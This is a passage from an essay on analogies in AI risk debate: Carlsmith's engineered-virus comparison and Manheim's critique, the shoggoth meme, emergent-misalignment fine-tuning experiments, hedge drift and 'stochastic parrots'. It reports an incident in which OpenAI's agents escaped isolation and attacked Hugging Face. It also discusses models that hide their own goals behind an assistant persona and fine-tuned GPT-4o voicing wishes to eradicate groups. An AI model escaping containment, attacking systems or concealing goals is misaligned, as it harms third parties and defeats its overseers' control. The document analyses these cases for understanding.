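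In the earlier formula, the shelved model is mild evidence for a higher *f*, because OpenAI found the fault before the public release. The attack is less encouraging, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it when OpenAI worked out, about a week after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack is also weak evidence for a lower *g*, because people were relying on the isolation as a safeguard and it failed against more capable agents. The evidence is weak because isolation restricts what a system can do without changing its goals, and because OpenAI survived the failure and could improve the safeguard afterwards.

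## Engineered viruses and the counting of differences

Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, from a talk he gave in March 2022 while working at Open Philanthropy, compares AI to an engineered virus to explain why making AI safe is unusually difficult. He thought the virus was a better analogy than a plane. If a plane crashes, "it's just there", but an engineered virus "gets harder and harder to contain" once it's out. For things like that, he said, "you just need much higher safety standards".

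Barnett included the virus in his list of ten AI analogies, but he ended the quotation just before Carlsmith's conclusion about safety standards, so his readers see only the frightening picture.

A small calculation shows why the conclusion makes sense for viruses. Suppose a leak infects one person, each infected person infects *R* others, and this happens *n* times before anyone intervenes. The total number of infections is

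1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ⁿ

If an infected person infects no one else (*R* = 0), the harm stops at one person, much as the damage from a plane crash stays at the crash site. If each infected person infects two others (*R* = 2) over ten rounds (*n* = 10), the total is 2,047 infections. Suppose the laboratory's neighbours will accept an average of one infection per century (all these numbers are invented). They can then accept a 1% chance of a leak each year in the first case, but only about a 1 in 200,000 chance in the second. If people notice the outbreak after three rounds instead of ten, the total is only 15 infections, and the neighbours can accept a 1 in 1,500 chance.

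For an escaped AI, *R* might be the number of further computers it takes over from each one it already controls. We can't learn that number from viruses. Carlsmith has a separate reason to think it could be high. Resources and control are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with bad goals would probably try to get more of them and resist being shut down. The virus only illustrates what follows if he is right. He was also fairly careful, saying that AI "might be analogous", and he put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 above 10%. Nothing suggests that he ever presented the virus as more than an illustration and then retreated.

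Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, his "if it gets out" is no longer hypothetical, though the damage seems to have been limited, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Manheim's list

David Manheim, who had criticised Barnett's own forecast as analogy in disguise, published *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* in 2024. "Biorisk" covers natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Manheim was worried about a general habit of comparing the two risks and wasn't answering Carlsmith in particular. He said such comparisons had directly inspired policies, and he thought the differences were "much more compelling than the analogies".

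He groups the differences under three headings. The first is what each danger can attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences over a very long time, whereas AI could also attack computer systems, governments and economies, few of which were built to withstand it. The second is how well people can limit the harm. Decades of effort have made laboratory accidents rarer, and a treaty bans biological weapons, but he estimated that only a few thousand people were working on managing AI risks, with no agreed way to respond. The third is standards. Disease reporting is compulsory and goes to well-known organisations, while in 2024 it was unclear what AI companies should report or to whom.

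Whether the differences he lists matter depends on what someone wants to infer from the comparison. The table sorts the main ones by their effect on three possible inferences, the first of which is Carlsmith's.

| Difference | An AI that could spread needs much higher safety standards | People would notice an escape, as they notice an outbreak | Rules like those for pathogens would work for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
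| AI can attack much more than bodies | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker |
| Far more people and money go into fighting disease | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker, unless AI catches up |
| Disease reporting is compulsory | Stronger | Weaker | No effect |
| A treaty bans biological weapons | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Careless pathogen researchers endanger themselves | No effect | No effect | Weaker |

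None of the differences weakens Carlsmith's inference, and three of them strengthen it. For example, if nobody has to report an escape, people will probably take longer to respond, so *n* will be larger and the standards need to be stricter. Carlsmith also said that even our biological laboratories aren't secure enough for a virus that would kill everyone. If Manheim is right that AI has weaker safeguards than biology, that is more reason to worry about AI. One commenter on Manheim's post concluded that AI risk looks at least as bad as biorisk and in many ways much worse. Anyone who cites the post's title as a reply to Carlsmith overlooks that Manheim's evidence supports Carlsmith's inference.

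The differences weaken the inference about detection more than the one about rules, though some weaken both. Manheim says that researchers mostly accept safety procedures for pathogens because the procedures protect them too. An AI researcher who skips a safety test is in no special danger, so a government that copied the procedures would probably need more inspectors to enforce them. AI also differs in having no treaty, but that is no reason to think a treaty would fail, since anyone who wants to copy biology's rules already knows that AI lacks them.

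Perhaps the most important difference for regulation came up only in the comments. A reader who knew some immunology objected to the suggestion that the field is well understood, since immunologists usually can't tell whether a new vaccine will cause a harmful reaction without running tests. Manheim replied that those tests at least exist, though they are expensive, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. If so, a rule that developers must prove a product safe before selling it would be much harder to apply to AI.

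Another reader pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim answered that those hosts have fairly fixed defences too. Neither said what would follow about AI if the other was right, so it's hard to see why crops matter to the analogy.

### One score for everything

Steven Byrnes, who argued against one version of the evolution analogy, objected to how Manheim framed his list. He wished the post had simply offered some differences between biorisk and AI risk. He thought its title and introduction instead suggested adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences to get a "General Factor of Analogizability".

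Steve Byrnes asked David Manheim whether the similarities between the two of them were more or less compelling than the differences. He thought the only sensible answer was to ask what the question meant. In a conversation about how hearts work across the animal kingdom, the two men are nearly identical, but in one about films they may have little in common. In his view, a difference can only be judged by whether it invalidates a particular point, not by whether it is compelling in general.

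The table supports him, because the same difference in reporting strengthens one inference, weakens another and does not affect the third. An overall score would have to count that difference as a single plus or minus. Manheim never calculated a score, but a phrase like "much more compelling" is hard to understand without one.

Manheim replied that his post already included the nuance Byrnes wanted. The post says comparison can still be a useful analytic tool, and it ends by calling the differences a caution against analogising, "not a reason on its own to reject parallel approaches". He offered two milder titles, one with the word "Often" added, and Byrnes thought both were improvements.

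Manheim's conclusion was modest from the start, and he didn't go back to a stronger one after the challenge. He also doesn't say that every inference from biology to AI fails. The exchange looks a little like a motte and bailey only because the title is blunter than the post, which is a problem mainly for people who cite it without reading further.

He also defended the framing itself. He agreed that ideal reasoners can keep the likenesses and differences apart, but said that people aren't doing that. He then used Byrnes's example to support his own side. If he kept hearing people say that anyone who dislikes Steve probably won't like David, he would feel comfortable telling them that Steve is, in general, an unhelpful guide to David.

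By the end, the two were closer than the title suggests. Manheim was happy for someone to say that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 taught us to intervene early, or that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control. He strongly opposed the general claim that AI needs regulating "the way biological pathogens are". On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, he also accepted comparisons between specific aspects of AI, biological and computer security. Each comparison he accepts specifies the feature it depends on. Carlsmith's does too, so Manheim should probably accept it, at least for the point about safety standards.

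### Sleeping on a mattress

Byrnes had made the same objection under Barnett's post a few months earlier. Nora Belrose, one of the AI optimists Barnett mentions, had recently compared language models to mattresses. Byrnes wrote that he would be very annoyed if somebody corrected her by saying that you can sleep on a mattress but not on a language model. He added that his favourite physics textbook compares electromagnetic fields to shaking strings and that Shakespeare compared a woman to a summer's day, and nobody minds that these things are mostly unlike each other.

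Byrnes's rule is to judge an analogy by the point someone uses it to make. Two very different things can make a good analogy if the point is sound and the comparison makes it clearer, but the analogy is bad if the point depends on a feature they don't share, however alike they are otherwise. This is close to Bartha's view of disanalogies, though Byrnes applies it to explanations as well. The rule means we can't tell whether Belrose's mattress was a good comparison until we know what she was arguing.

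For the same reason, Byrnes complained that Barnett had presented his ten examples without their context. That complaint is justified in Carlsmith's case, because Barnett left out the sentence where Carlsmith says which feature of the virus matters.

### The rest of the picture

Barnett agreed that whether an analogy helps or misleads depends on what someone is arguing. But he had also written that "a giant heap of additional speculation" comes with the basic idea, even when that idea is worth understanding. If the speculation leaves people with false beliefs about AI, a critic can reasonably attack the analogy, even if the speaker never used it as a premise.

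Byrnes concedes some of this. He says that people who use an analogy to make a valid point usually also choose words whose associations favour their side, which he finds sad but thinks everyone does. He also argued in reply to Manheim that nobody can communicate without analogies. Even "AI runs on computer chips" makes listeners think of other things that run on chips, which helps in some ways and misleads in others. That's a good reason not to demand a comparison with no misleading associations, but some comparisons may still mislead much more than others.

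The engineered virus has associations that Carlsmith presumably didn't want. A virus may evolve around a vaccine, but it doesn't plan or work out what doctors will do next. Carlsmith had said earlier in the talk that an AI that went wrong would actively work against people's efforts to stop it, perhaps with more intelligence than theirs. Someone who remembered only the virus could miss this and conclude that better security and a quick response from AI developers would be enough. So irrelevant features of a frightening comparison can also make people worry too little.

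Finding out how often this happens would require measuring what listeners came to believe, which neither Barnett nor Manheim did. Manheim relies on his experience of such discussions, in which he says people either make the comparison carefully and mention the relevant differences or make it badly.

### Two objections to Ruth

Suppose the hospital wants its AI system to send messages to outside computers. Ruth tells the town meeting that the system should first pass much stricter tests than ordinary software. If it went wrong, she says, it would be like an engineered virus, because it could copy itself between computers faster than anyone could remove it.

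Ben objects that viruses infect living cells and programs don't. This is true, but it doesn't weaken Ruth's argument, because it changes neither *R* nor *n*. The same goes for any number of other differences that leave *R* and *n* unchanged.

Now suppose Ben says instead that the system runs only on the supplier's own machines and has no way to copy itself anywhere else. If he's right, *R* is 0. Under the invented standard used for the laboratory, the acceptable chance of failure rises from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100, so this one difference is enough to remove Ruth's reason for unusually strict tests. The system might still give patients bad advice, but that's a different argument. Ruth can dispute Ben's claim by showing that the system could get around the restriction, but not by listing more ways programs resemble viruses.

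Byrnes's rule gives the right result for both objections. But if several nurses refused to touch the computers after the meeting because they thought they might catch something, Ben's remark about living cells would become worth making, since it would correct a false belief that Ruth's comparison caused. It would give Ruth a reason to choose another comparison, perhaps a rumour that spreads faster than anyone can correct it, but her case for strict tests would stay the same. Barnett is right that a critic may attack the whole picture, as long as the critic doesn't then claim to have refuted the inference.

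Ruth would be in a weaker position if she had said only that AI is like a virus. Ben couldn't know which features she meant, so he could fairly object to any that might mislead people. Her position would also be weaker if she offered the virus as a general model for thinking about AI, as Cotra did with her animals when Wiblin asked for mental models. People use a general model to answer questions that haven't come up yet, and almost any difference between AI and viruses could matter to one of them.

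## The shoggoth drawing and how hedges get lost in retelling

A well-known drawing shows a language model as a monster with tentacles and many eyes, wearing a small smiling mask. Carlsmith told his audience which feature of a virus he had in mind, but this drawing came with almost no explanation, so people have had to decide for themselves what it means. Some use it to explain how developers train chatbots, and others offer it as an account of what chatbots really are. The weak and strong readings here mostly belong to different people, whereas the question in earlier sections was whether one speaker moved between them.

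### A monster drawn in Microsoft Paint

Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's horror story *At the Mountains of Madness*. They are shapeless creatures that an ancient alien race creates as slaves. They change form to suit each task and eventually bring down their makers' civilisation. The comparison with AI first applied to an image rather than the program that made it. Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, trace it back to 2015, when a Reddit user saw a strange, many-eyed image made by a Google program and asked whether the program had created a shoggoth.

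The drawing dates from 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face (Artificial Intelligence)*. Somebody had written on Twitter that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and so had modified it to be understandable. A user called Tetraspace replied with two nearly identical monsters drawn in Microsoft Paint, labeled "GPT-3" on the left and "GPT-3 + RLHF" on the right, where the monster wears the mask.

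RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training with ratings that Anna compared to paying a salesman. A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. RLHF then makes its answers more helpful and polite.

Goujon and Ricci report that Tetraspace described the creature as an "incomprehensible-eldritch-horror". In *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, hedonicescalator reports second-hand that Tetraspace wanted a recognisable shorthand for something inhuman and incomprehensible. Both accounts are about how little we understand what kind of thing a language model is, however polite its replies. Neither mentions hostility or a plan.

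Still, "horror" is not a neutral word, and readers who know how Lovecraft's story ends could easily take the drawing as a warning. hedonicescalator argues that even in the story, the shoggoths' revolt is more like a badly adjusted machine malfunctioning than a deliberate rebellion.

### Other people's shoggoths

In February 2023, another Twitter user posted a more elaborate, labelled version. The monster's largest opening stands for the first stage of training, on unlabelled text. A human face stands for the next stage, on a smaller set of examples, and a smiling yellow ball stands for RLHF. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used this version to explain the three stages in a series of posts that, according to Goujon and Ricci, got nearly 700,000 views. This is the illustrative reading, since a reader could learn the order of the stages from the drawing and still think that chatbots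 are harmless.

Know Your Meme defines the picture as the idea that the "true powers" of chatbots are hidden so that companies can sell the bots to the public. This adds a claim that Tetraspace doesn't seem to have made, since something can be incomprehensible without being powerful.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi accepted the comparison in an essay for The Economist in June 2023, but for a different reason. Shalizi explains in a blog post, *On Shoggothim* (2023), that they think a language model is a shoggoth because it simplifies and abstracts the chaotic mass of human writing on the web. He thinks it is more like a library catalogue than an individual mind, and places it in an older family of monsters that includes the market.

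Someone who suspects that a chatbot hides an alien mind and someone who thinks it's a kind of catalogue can both call it a shoggoth. The drawing's popularity among researchers is very weak evidence for either view.

### What comes off with the face paint

In June 2025, Berg and Rosenblatt used the drawing to interpret an experiment in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025), an opinion piece for the Wall Street Journal. Their company, AE Studio, had run the experiment with $10 of credit on OpenAI's platform. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which means they trained it further, on a few examples of computer code with security flaws. Then they asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it would prefer for various groups of people.

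The unmodified model gave friendly answers, but the fine-tuned one sometimes wished for the eradication of Jews or of white people, and once for a Congress of puppets under its control. Berg and Rosenblatt write that developers paint a friendly face on the Shoggoth, and "now we know how easily that face paint comes off".

Even without the shoggoth comparison, the experiment supports the alarming conclusion that a little training on an unrelated task can undo a lot of safety training. Betley, Tan and colleagues had already found the same effect and named it emergent misalignment. But Berg and Rosenblatt also say that the disturbing tendencies "lie beneath" the safety training. That is a claim about the model before anyone fine-tuned it, and their result has at least two other explanations.

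In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, say they think a language model learns from its training text to imitate a huge range of characters, and that later training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is probably not a kind and competent assistant, so training on such code makes a malicious character a better guess about who the model is supposed to be playing. On this account, Berg and Rosenblatt gave the model a new mask and didn't reveal what was behind the old one.

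*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers the other interpretation. Its experiments suggest that the model loses its inhibitions and moves back towards the original text predictor. The paint still comes off in this interpretation, but what is underneath hasn't turned evil.

In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiments, described a comparison that helps to choose between these explanations. Models that learned to write insecure code from examples where the user had asked for it showed basically no misalignment. If fine-tuning rubbed off the paint, we'd expect similar code to have a similar effect. If fine-tuning teaches the model which character to play, the difference makes sense, because writing flawed code for someone who wants it is no sign of malice. This favours the new-mask explanation, though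 it doesn't prove that nothing is behind the mask.

Berg and Rosenblatt also cite OpenAI's discovery of a "misaligned persona" in its models, but a persona sounds more like another mask than like a shoggoth.

They also get the history backwards. They write that results like these led some researchers to call language models Shoggoths, but Tetraspace's drawing predates their experiment by more than two years. A reader who thinks the name came from the experiments will naturally treat it as a finding.

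### A shoggoth with an "if"

Marks and his co-authors also use the drawing, but as a hypothesis. In the masked shoggoth view, as they call it, the model has its own goals and plays the assistant only because doing so serves them. This claim is much more specific than "incomprehensible", and evidence can count against it. They put the operating system view at the other extreme, where the model is a neutral simulation and any goals belong to the character inside it. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism switches between characters, perhaps to keep users engaged, without any larger plan.

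In one test they gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a request for a poem about cats, but left out the formatting that marks a conversation. The model carried on as if the request were a line in a programming file. They count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because the model usually shows no coherent goals once it's outside a conversation. (A shoggoth that hid its goals everywhere would look the same, but then it's hard to see what could count against it.)

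Another test points the other way. In it, a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and a program for poisoning a city's water. The user's message stops just before the result. The model filled in "heads", for the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its assistant training, the same model mostly split about evenly across 50 versions of the test. So the trained model isn't a purely neutral predictor. A shoggoth with preferences would explain this, but so would an assistant whose preferences influence everything the model writes.

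The researchers say they are "genuinely uncertain" which view is right, and that much more training of the later kind could give models goals that belong to no character. Their employer sells Claude and might prefer the reassuring view, so it would be good for outsiders to repeat the tests. But the post's conclusions rest on the experiments, and the drawing is only used to name one of the options.

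### Losing a "sometimes"

*Hedge drift and advanced motte-and-bailey*, an older LessWrong post, describes how a claim can get stronger without anybody changing position. The first person to make the claim qualifies it. Others leave out some of the qualifications when they repeat it, and after enough retellings only the bold version is left. The first person still holds the careful version and can truthfully say so.

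The fine-tuning experiment is a better example of lost hedges than the drawing, which had no hedges. Later users added hidden powers and secret goals to the drawing. In their summary of the experiment, Betley and colleagues say that the fine-tuned models were inconsistent and sometimes acted aligned. Evans likewise said that GPT-4o wasn't misaligned "with very high probability". Berg and Rosenblatt write near the top of their article that GPT-4o began to fantasise about America's downfall "unprompted", and mention only much later that their model sometimes stayed helpful or refused to engage.

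Al-Sibai, in *This Machine Hates*, an article for the website Futurism, then told readers that all it took was "some tricky prompting" and $10. This changes what the experiment shows, because fine-tuning produces a different model, while prompting leaves the model as it is. If prompting had been enough, ordinary users could have gotten a hateful answer from the ordinary product. Views by the Bay's *The Monster That's About to be Unleashed* (2025), a blog post published the day after the opinion piece, said that researchers had nicknamed "out-of-control artificial intelligence" after Lovecraft's creature, although the chatbot Tetraspace had drawn was, if anything, under control.

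Retelling doesn't always remove hedges. Al-Sibai called the name "tongue-in-cheek", a qualification missing from Berg and Rosenblatt's article. The LessWrong post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* presents Anthropic's hypotheses as hypotheses and considers what follows if each is true. Dumas, also on LessWrong, combines the coin test with a picture of a mask that influences its shoggoth, and labels this "one interpretation". Hedges may last longer among readers who would notice their absence, but these few examples can't establish that.

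### Agreeing on one sentence

In late 2025, *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* applied hedge drift to arguments about AI policy. One of its examples is the Superintelligence Statement, a short public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Dean W. Ball, who writes about AI policy, objected that the statement was a prelude to demanding that global institutions have a monopoly on the technology. He wrote that there is no consensus for such a monopoly, so the statement would create "a false appearance of consensus".

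The post's other example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The motte is the claim in the book's title, which is unusually bold for a motte and works as one only because some people have already agreed to it. The feared baileys are that Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem is right, or that we need a vast regulatory apparatus that may not even solve it.

The post's author shares the fear of disaster, thinks Ball's concern is reasonable, and considers three responses. People could let the argument run its course, but the false impressions would remain. They could avoid saying anything that others might stretch, but that would rule out almost any public statement. Or they could be open about what else they want. The author thinks MIRI has mostly done this, for example by saying that countries should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, but that other groups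 haven't always.

The author has no specific solution but favours a compromise. People who seek agreement on simple statements should acknowledge the danger and make some effort to prevent it. People who worry about where those statements lead should give the first group some slack, though not "infinite slack". Openness is the most useful part of this, but it has a limit, because a person who signs the statement and wants nothing more has no further aim to disclose and can still become part of somebody else's consensus.

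### Can a crowd shift?

None of these people made a motte-and-bailey shift by the single-speaker test. Berg and Rosenblatt make a strong claim that their evidence doesn't fully support, but there is no evidence that they retreated from it. Toner used the drawing to explain training, and nothing shows that she used it to prove anything further.

It can still feel like a shift to an outsider. Suppose that 90 people use the shoggoth carefully and 10 use it carelessly, but each careless post reaches 30 times as many readers as a careful one (the numbers are invented). Then about 77% of what readers see is careless. When a reader complains, a careful person is likely to reply that nobody serious believes that. The complaint on LessWrong about effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, is similar. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* points out that when a movement is growing,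 most of the people you hear from are newcomers who haven't fully understood it, however careful its leaders are.

The reader in this example has a real grievance, but the 90 careful people did nothing wrong. They can't be retreating from the strong claim, because they never made it.

Shackel's charge against groups doesn't fit these writers either, because it requires a shared doctrine and they share only a drawing. Farrell and Shalizi's catalogue and Berg and Rosenblatt's alien intelligence are rival theories.

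An organisation, however, can shift between claims even if none of its employees does. If a company's press office announces that its model is safe, while its scientists tell critics that they only meant it had passed some tests, the company has shifted, because it speaks through both and could correct either.

People who sign a joint statement are somewhere in between, since they are jointly responsible only for the sentence they signed. This suggests a way to test Ball's worry. If the organisers later present the signatures as support for a global monopoly, the organisers will have shifted but the signatories won't have. If the organisers argue for the monopoly separately, on its merits, nobody will have shifted. Ball was predicting what the organisers would do next, so the objection isn't evidence that they did it.

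### What the originator owes

The hedge drift post argues that people who foresee the drift should act against it, because anyone with strong reason to expect something bad should prevent it if they can do so fairly simply. It adds that doing nothing is close to dishonest, even for someone who never wanted their claim to be exaggerated.

Nobody can police every retelling, but writers can be expected to take simple precautions. Berg and Rosenblatt could have written "after we retrained it" where they wrote "unprompted", losing only a little drama. If careful researchers go further and give their work dull, heavily qualified titles, journalists may just write about the careless ones. Tetraspace could hardly have foreseen that a quick reply on Twitter would end up in the Wall Street Journal. Betley and colleagues had already put their qualification in the summary, where it was hard to miss,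 so it's difficult to say what more they should have done.

Some originators may welcome the loss of their hedges, since other people then spread the strong version while the originators stay in the motte. An originator's silence is weak evidence of this. If someone who wants the exaggeration stays silent 95% of the time, and someone who is merely busy stays silent 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. The claim becoming more exciting as it spread is also weak evidence, because people prefer to repeat exciting things whatever the originator wanted.

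Selective corrections by the originator would be more telling. If a researcher complains within the hour when a newspaper calls her finding minor, but shares an article that calls it proof of a monster, lack of time doesn't explain her failure to correct the article. Keeping the same wording after someone has pointed out how people misread it would also count against her, and a private message calling the misreading useful would be nearly conclusive. No such evidence has come to light about Tetraspace, Betley and colleagues or the organisers of the Superintelligence Statement, so ordinary loss of detail is the better guess.

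## The phrase "stochastic parrot" and the limits of language models

In 2021, four researchers called language models "stochastic parrots", now the best-known sceptical comparison in the AI debate. A parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean, and "stochastic" means random, but with some outcomes more likely than others. People have since used the phrase to suggest that the models don't understand language, that they can't do anything new, or that warnings about their power are fantasy. Recent results refute some of these claims but have almost no bearing on others.

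### What the parrot does in the paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine ...". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot.

The phrase is a label for this description, not evidence for it. The paper gives two reasons for the description: the training data contains only the form of language, and models succeed on tests of understanding by relying on accidental clues in the test data, as researchers can show by removing the clues. Both reasons would be just as strong without the comparison to a parrot.

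The paper then argues that fluent text can cause harm because readers assume that somebody meant it and will stand behind it. A model can therefore spread stereotypes, or help extremists fill a recruitment forum with apparent supporters. In one real case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper treats being a parrot as part of what makes a model dangerous, so the claim that models are harmless because they are only parrots reverses its argument.

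"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also claims that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". It's hard to say what limit this sets, because if every success is taken to show that the task could be done by manipulating form, the claim doesn't rule anything out. The paper's claim that a model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world" is more definite, and researchers can test it.

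### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The argument that a system can't learn meaning from form alone is older than the phrase "stochastic parrot". *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), sets it out, and *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the debate back to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. Form is the visible or audible part of language, such as letters and sounds. Meaning, as *Climbing towards NLU* defines it, is the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate. A language model is any system trained only to predict strings of text. Because its training includes only one side of the relation, Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation, even in principle.

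In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it's excellent at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B gets on with building one, the octopus can send only a vague, encouraging reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

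The octopus is a very good illustration. Most people never notice that form and meaning are different, because they experience both at once, and the story separates them. But the octopus can't be evidence, for the same reason that Yudkowsky and Soares's dragons can't. Bender and Koller decided what it would fail to do. The story makes it seem obvious that no amount of pattern-finding in the messages could help with a bear, but somebody who rejects the argument would dispute that.

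Bender and Koller also typed A's plea into GPT-2, a real language model of the time, and got useless replies. The replies were evidence, but only about GPT-2. A current chatbot would probably give A sensible advice, but this doesn't show much either, because the web is full of advice about bears, whereas A and B had never discussed them.

A better test uses the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small model to predict legal moves using only written records of games. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered position. So a system can learn something about what symbols represent from the symbols alone, which counts against the 2021 paper's general denial that language models have any model of the world. The result doesn't refute Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning as they define it,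 because an Othello player isn't trying to communicate anything by making a move.

### From "doesn't understand" to "can't"

David Manheim, who had earlier criticised comparisons between AI and biological risks, complained on X that people keep repeating the phrase "stochastic parrot", "often without any mental process behind it to specify what the argument is". The journalist Jesse Singal quotes this complaint in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid* and praises Manheim for then working out what the arguments might be. Manheim's *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) calls the critique "undead" because it is refuted under some interpretations and still valid under others, and nobody has defined it clearly.

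Some people who borrowed the phrase have used it to describe a limit on what language models can do. In 2022, the machine-learning researchers Lindholm, Wahlström, Lindsten and Schön interpreted it as highlighting that the models are limited by their training data and simply repeat its contents with some randomness. That goes beyond saying that models don't understand, because it suggests that they can't produce anything really new.

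Newspapers have discussed the parrot metaphor alongside claims about AI catastrophe. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) introduces Bender as the phrase's creator and explains that a chatbot repeats whatever is most probable without understanding it. It then says she wants people to stop taking seriously both what chatbots say and industry leaders' predictions of apocalypse or utopia. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) explains the metaphor just after reporting that *The AI Con*, Bender's 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, finds no reason to think AI could cause an apocalypse. Neither article says that doubts about an AI apocalypse follow from the metaphor, though a reader could easily think so.

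Bender gives El Español a different reason. She says people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which somebody has built an all-powerful machine or is about to, and she calls this a fantasy that helps companies sell their products. But a warning can help sales and still be true, so her argument doesn't show that such machines are impossible or far off.

Bender makes the clearest claim about inability in Bender, Costello and colleagues' *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview recorded in October 2024. Costello quoted Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as saying that students should tell a language model to clone TikTok, capture its users, steal its music, write the program in 30 seconds and publish it. Bender replied that this showed "a complete ignorance about how large language models work", and added, "No, you can't instruct it to do that for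 you." She was using an account of how models work as a reason to expect failure, which is the evidential reading. Her other point, that a social network is valuable because of its people and their interactions, is still a good objection to Schmidt.

### What the new results refute

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. (Epoch had corrected the set in the meantime and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable.)

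A system that could only repeat its training data wouldn't get such a score unless the answers had leaked. Leaks are always a risk with published tests, but they are a poor explanation for new proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

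The same has happened in programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't show that Claude could clone TikTok in 30 seconds. But it makes it very hard to argue that the way such systems work prevents them from writing large amounts of working software.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 similarly refutes anyone who took "parrot" to mean harmless. The harm to Hugging Face didn't depend on whether OpenAI's agents understood what they were doing. The attack wasn't an apocalypse, so it doesn't refute *The AI Con* on that point.

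Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument can respond to these results in two ways. They can say that the models still have only form, but then they must accept that form is enough for research-level mathematics and that a lack of meaning is a poor reason to expect failure. Or they can say that developers now train models on more than predicting text, for example on pictures, people's ratings and whether a program passes its tests. In that case, Bender and Koller may be right about language models as they strictly define them, but their argument doesn't cover the systems people use. Either way, the argument gives little support to a forecast of what the next system won't be able to do.

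The results don't settle whether language models understand anything, but people who predicted failure from a lack of understanding can't simply ignore them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth from the town meeting thought there was a 60% chance that language models understand nothing. She thought this would make success at hard mathematics less likely, so she gave a score like Astra's a 10% chance if models understand nothing and a 30% chance if they understand something. Her likelihood ratio is then 1/3, and her 60% falls to about 33% after she sees the score.

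Ruth could have said from the start that understanding has no effect on test scores. Her ratio would then be 1 and she could stay at 60%, but she would have had no reason to predict failure. If she predicts that models will fail because they don't understand, and then says after they succeed that success has nothing to do with understanding, she has retreated to the motte. If she then predicts that they will fail the next task because they don't understand, she has made the full shift.

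### "Parrots can't write code"

Suppose the company selling the hospital its AI system sends a representative to the meeting. Somebody in the audience calls the system a stochastic parrot. The representative answers that no parrot has ever written a computer program, so the system obviously understands what it tells patients.

He's right about parrots, but the disanalogy is irrelevant, because nobody's argument depended on what birds can do. Bender says in *Unsafe AI for Education* that the verb "to parrot" would have been a better source for the metaphor, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. In the same interview, Costello suggests that models produce new sentences and so aren't really parroting. Bender replies that the word "stochastic" covers this, because it means they don't repeat things verbatim.

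The representative has a good reply to the claim that the system can only repeat what it has read. But to answer the argument from form and meaning, he needs to attack one of its premises. He could argue that a system can work out what speakers intend from text alone, or that this system has learned from more than text. An impressive program may be some evidence for either, but it doesn't settle which is true or whether Bender and Koller have defined meaning correctly.

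His reply also doesn't address the hospital's main worry. A model that can solve FrontierMath problems might still tell a patient, in perfect English, to take the wrong dose, and the patient would probably assume somebody had checked the advice. Bender and colleagues were concerned about who is accountable for such text, which a higher test score would not show.

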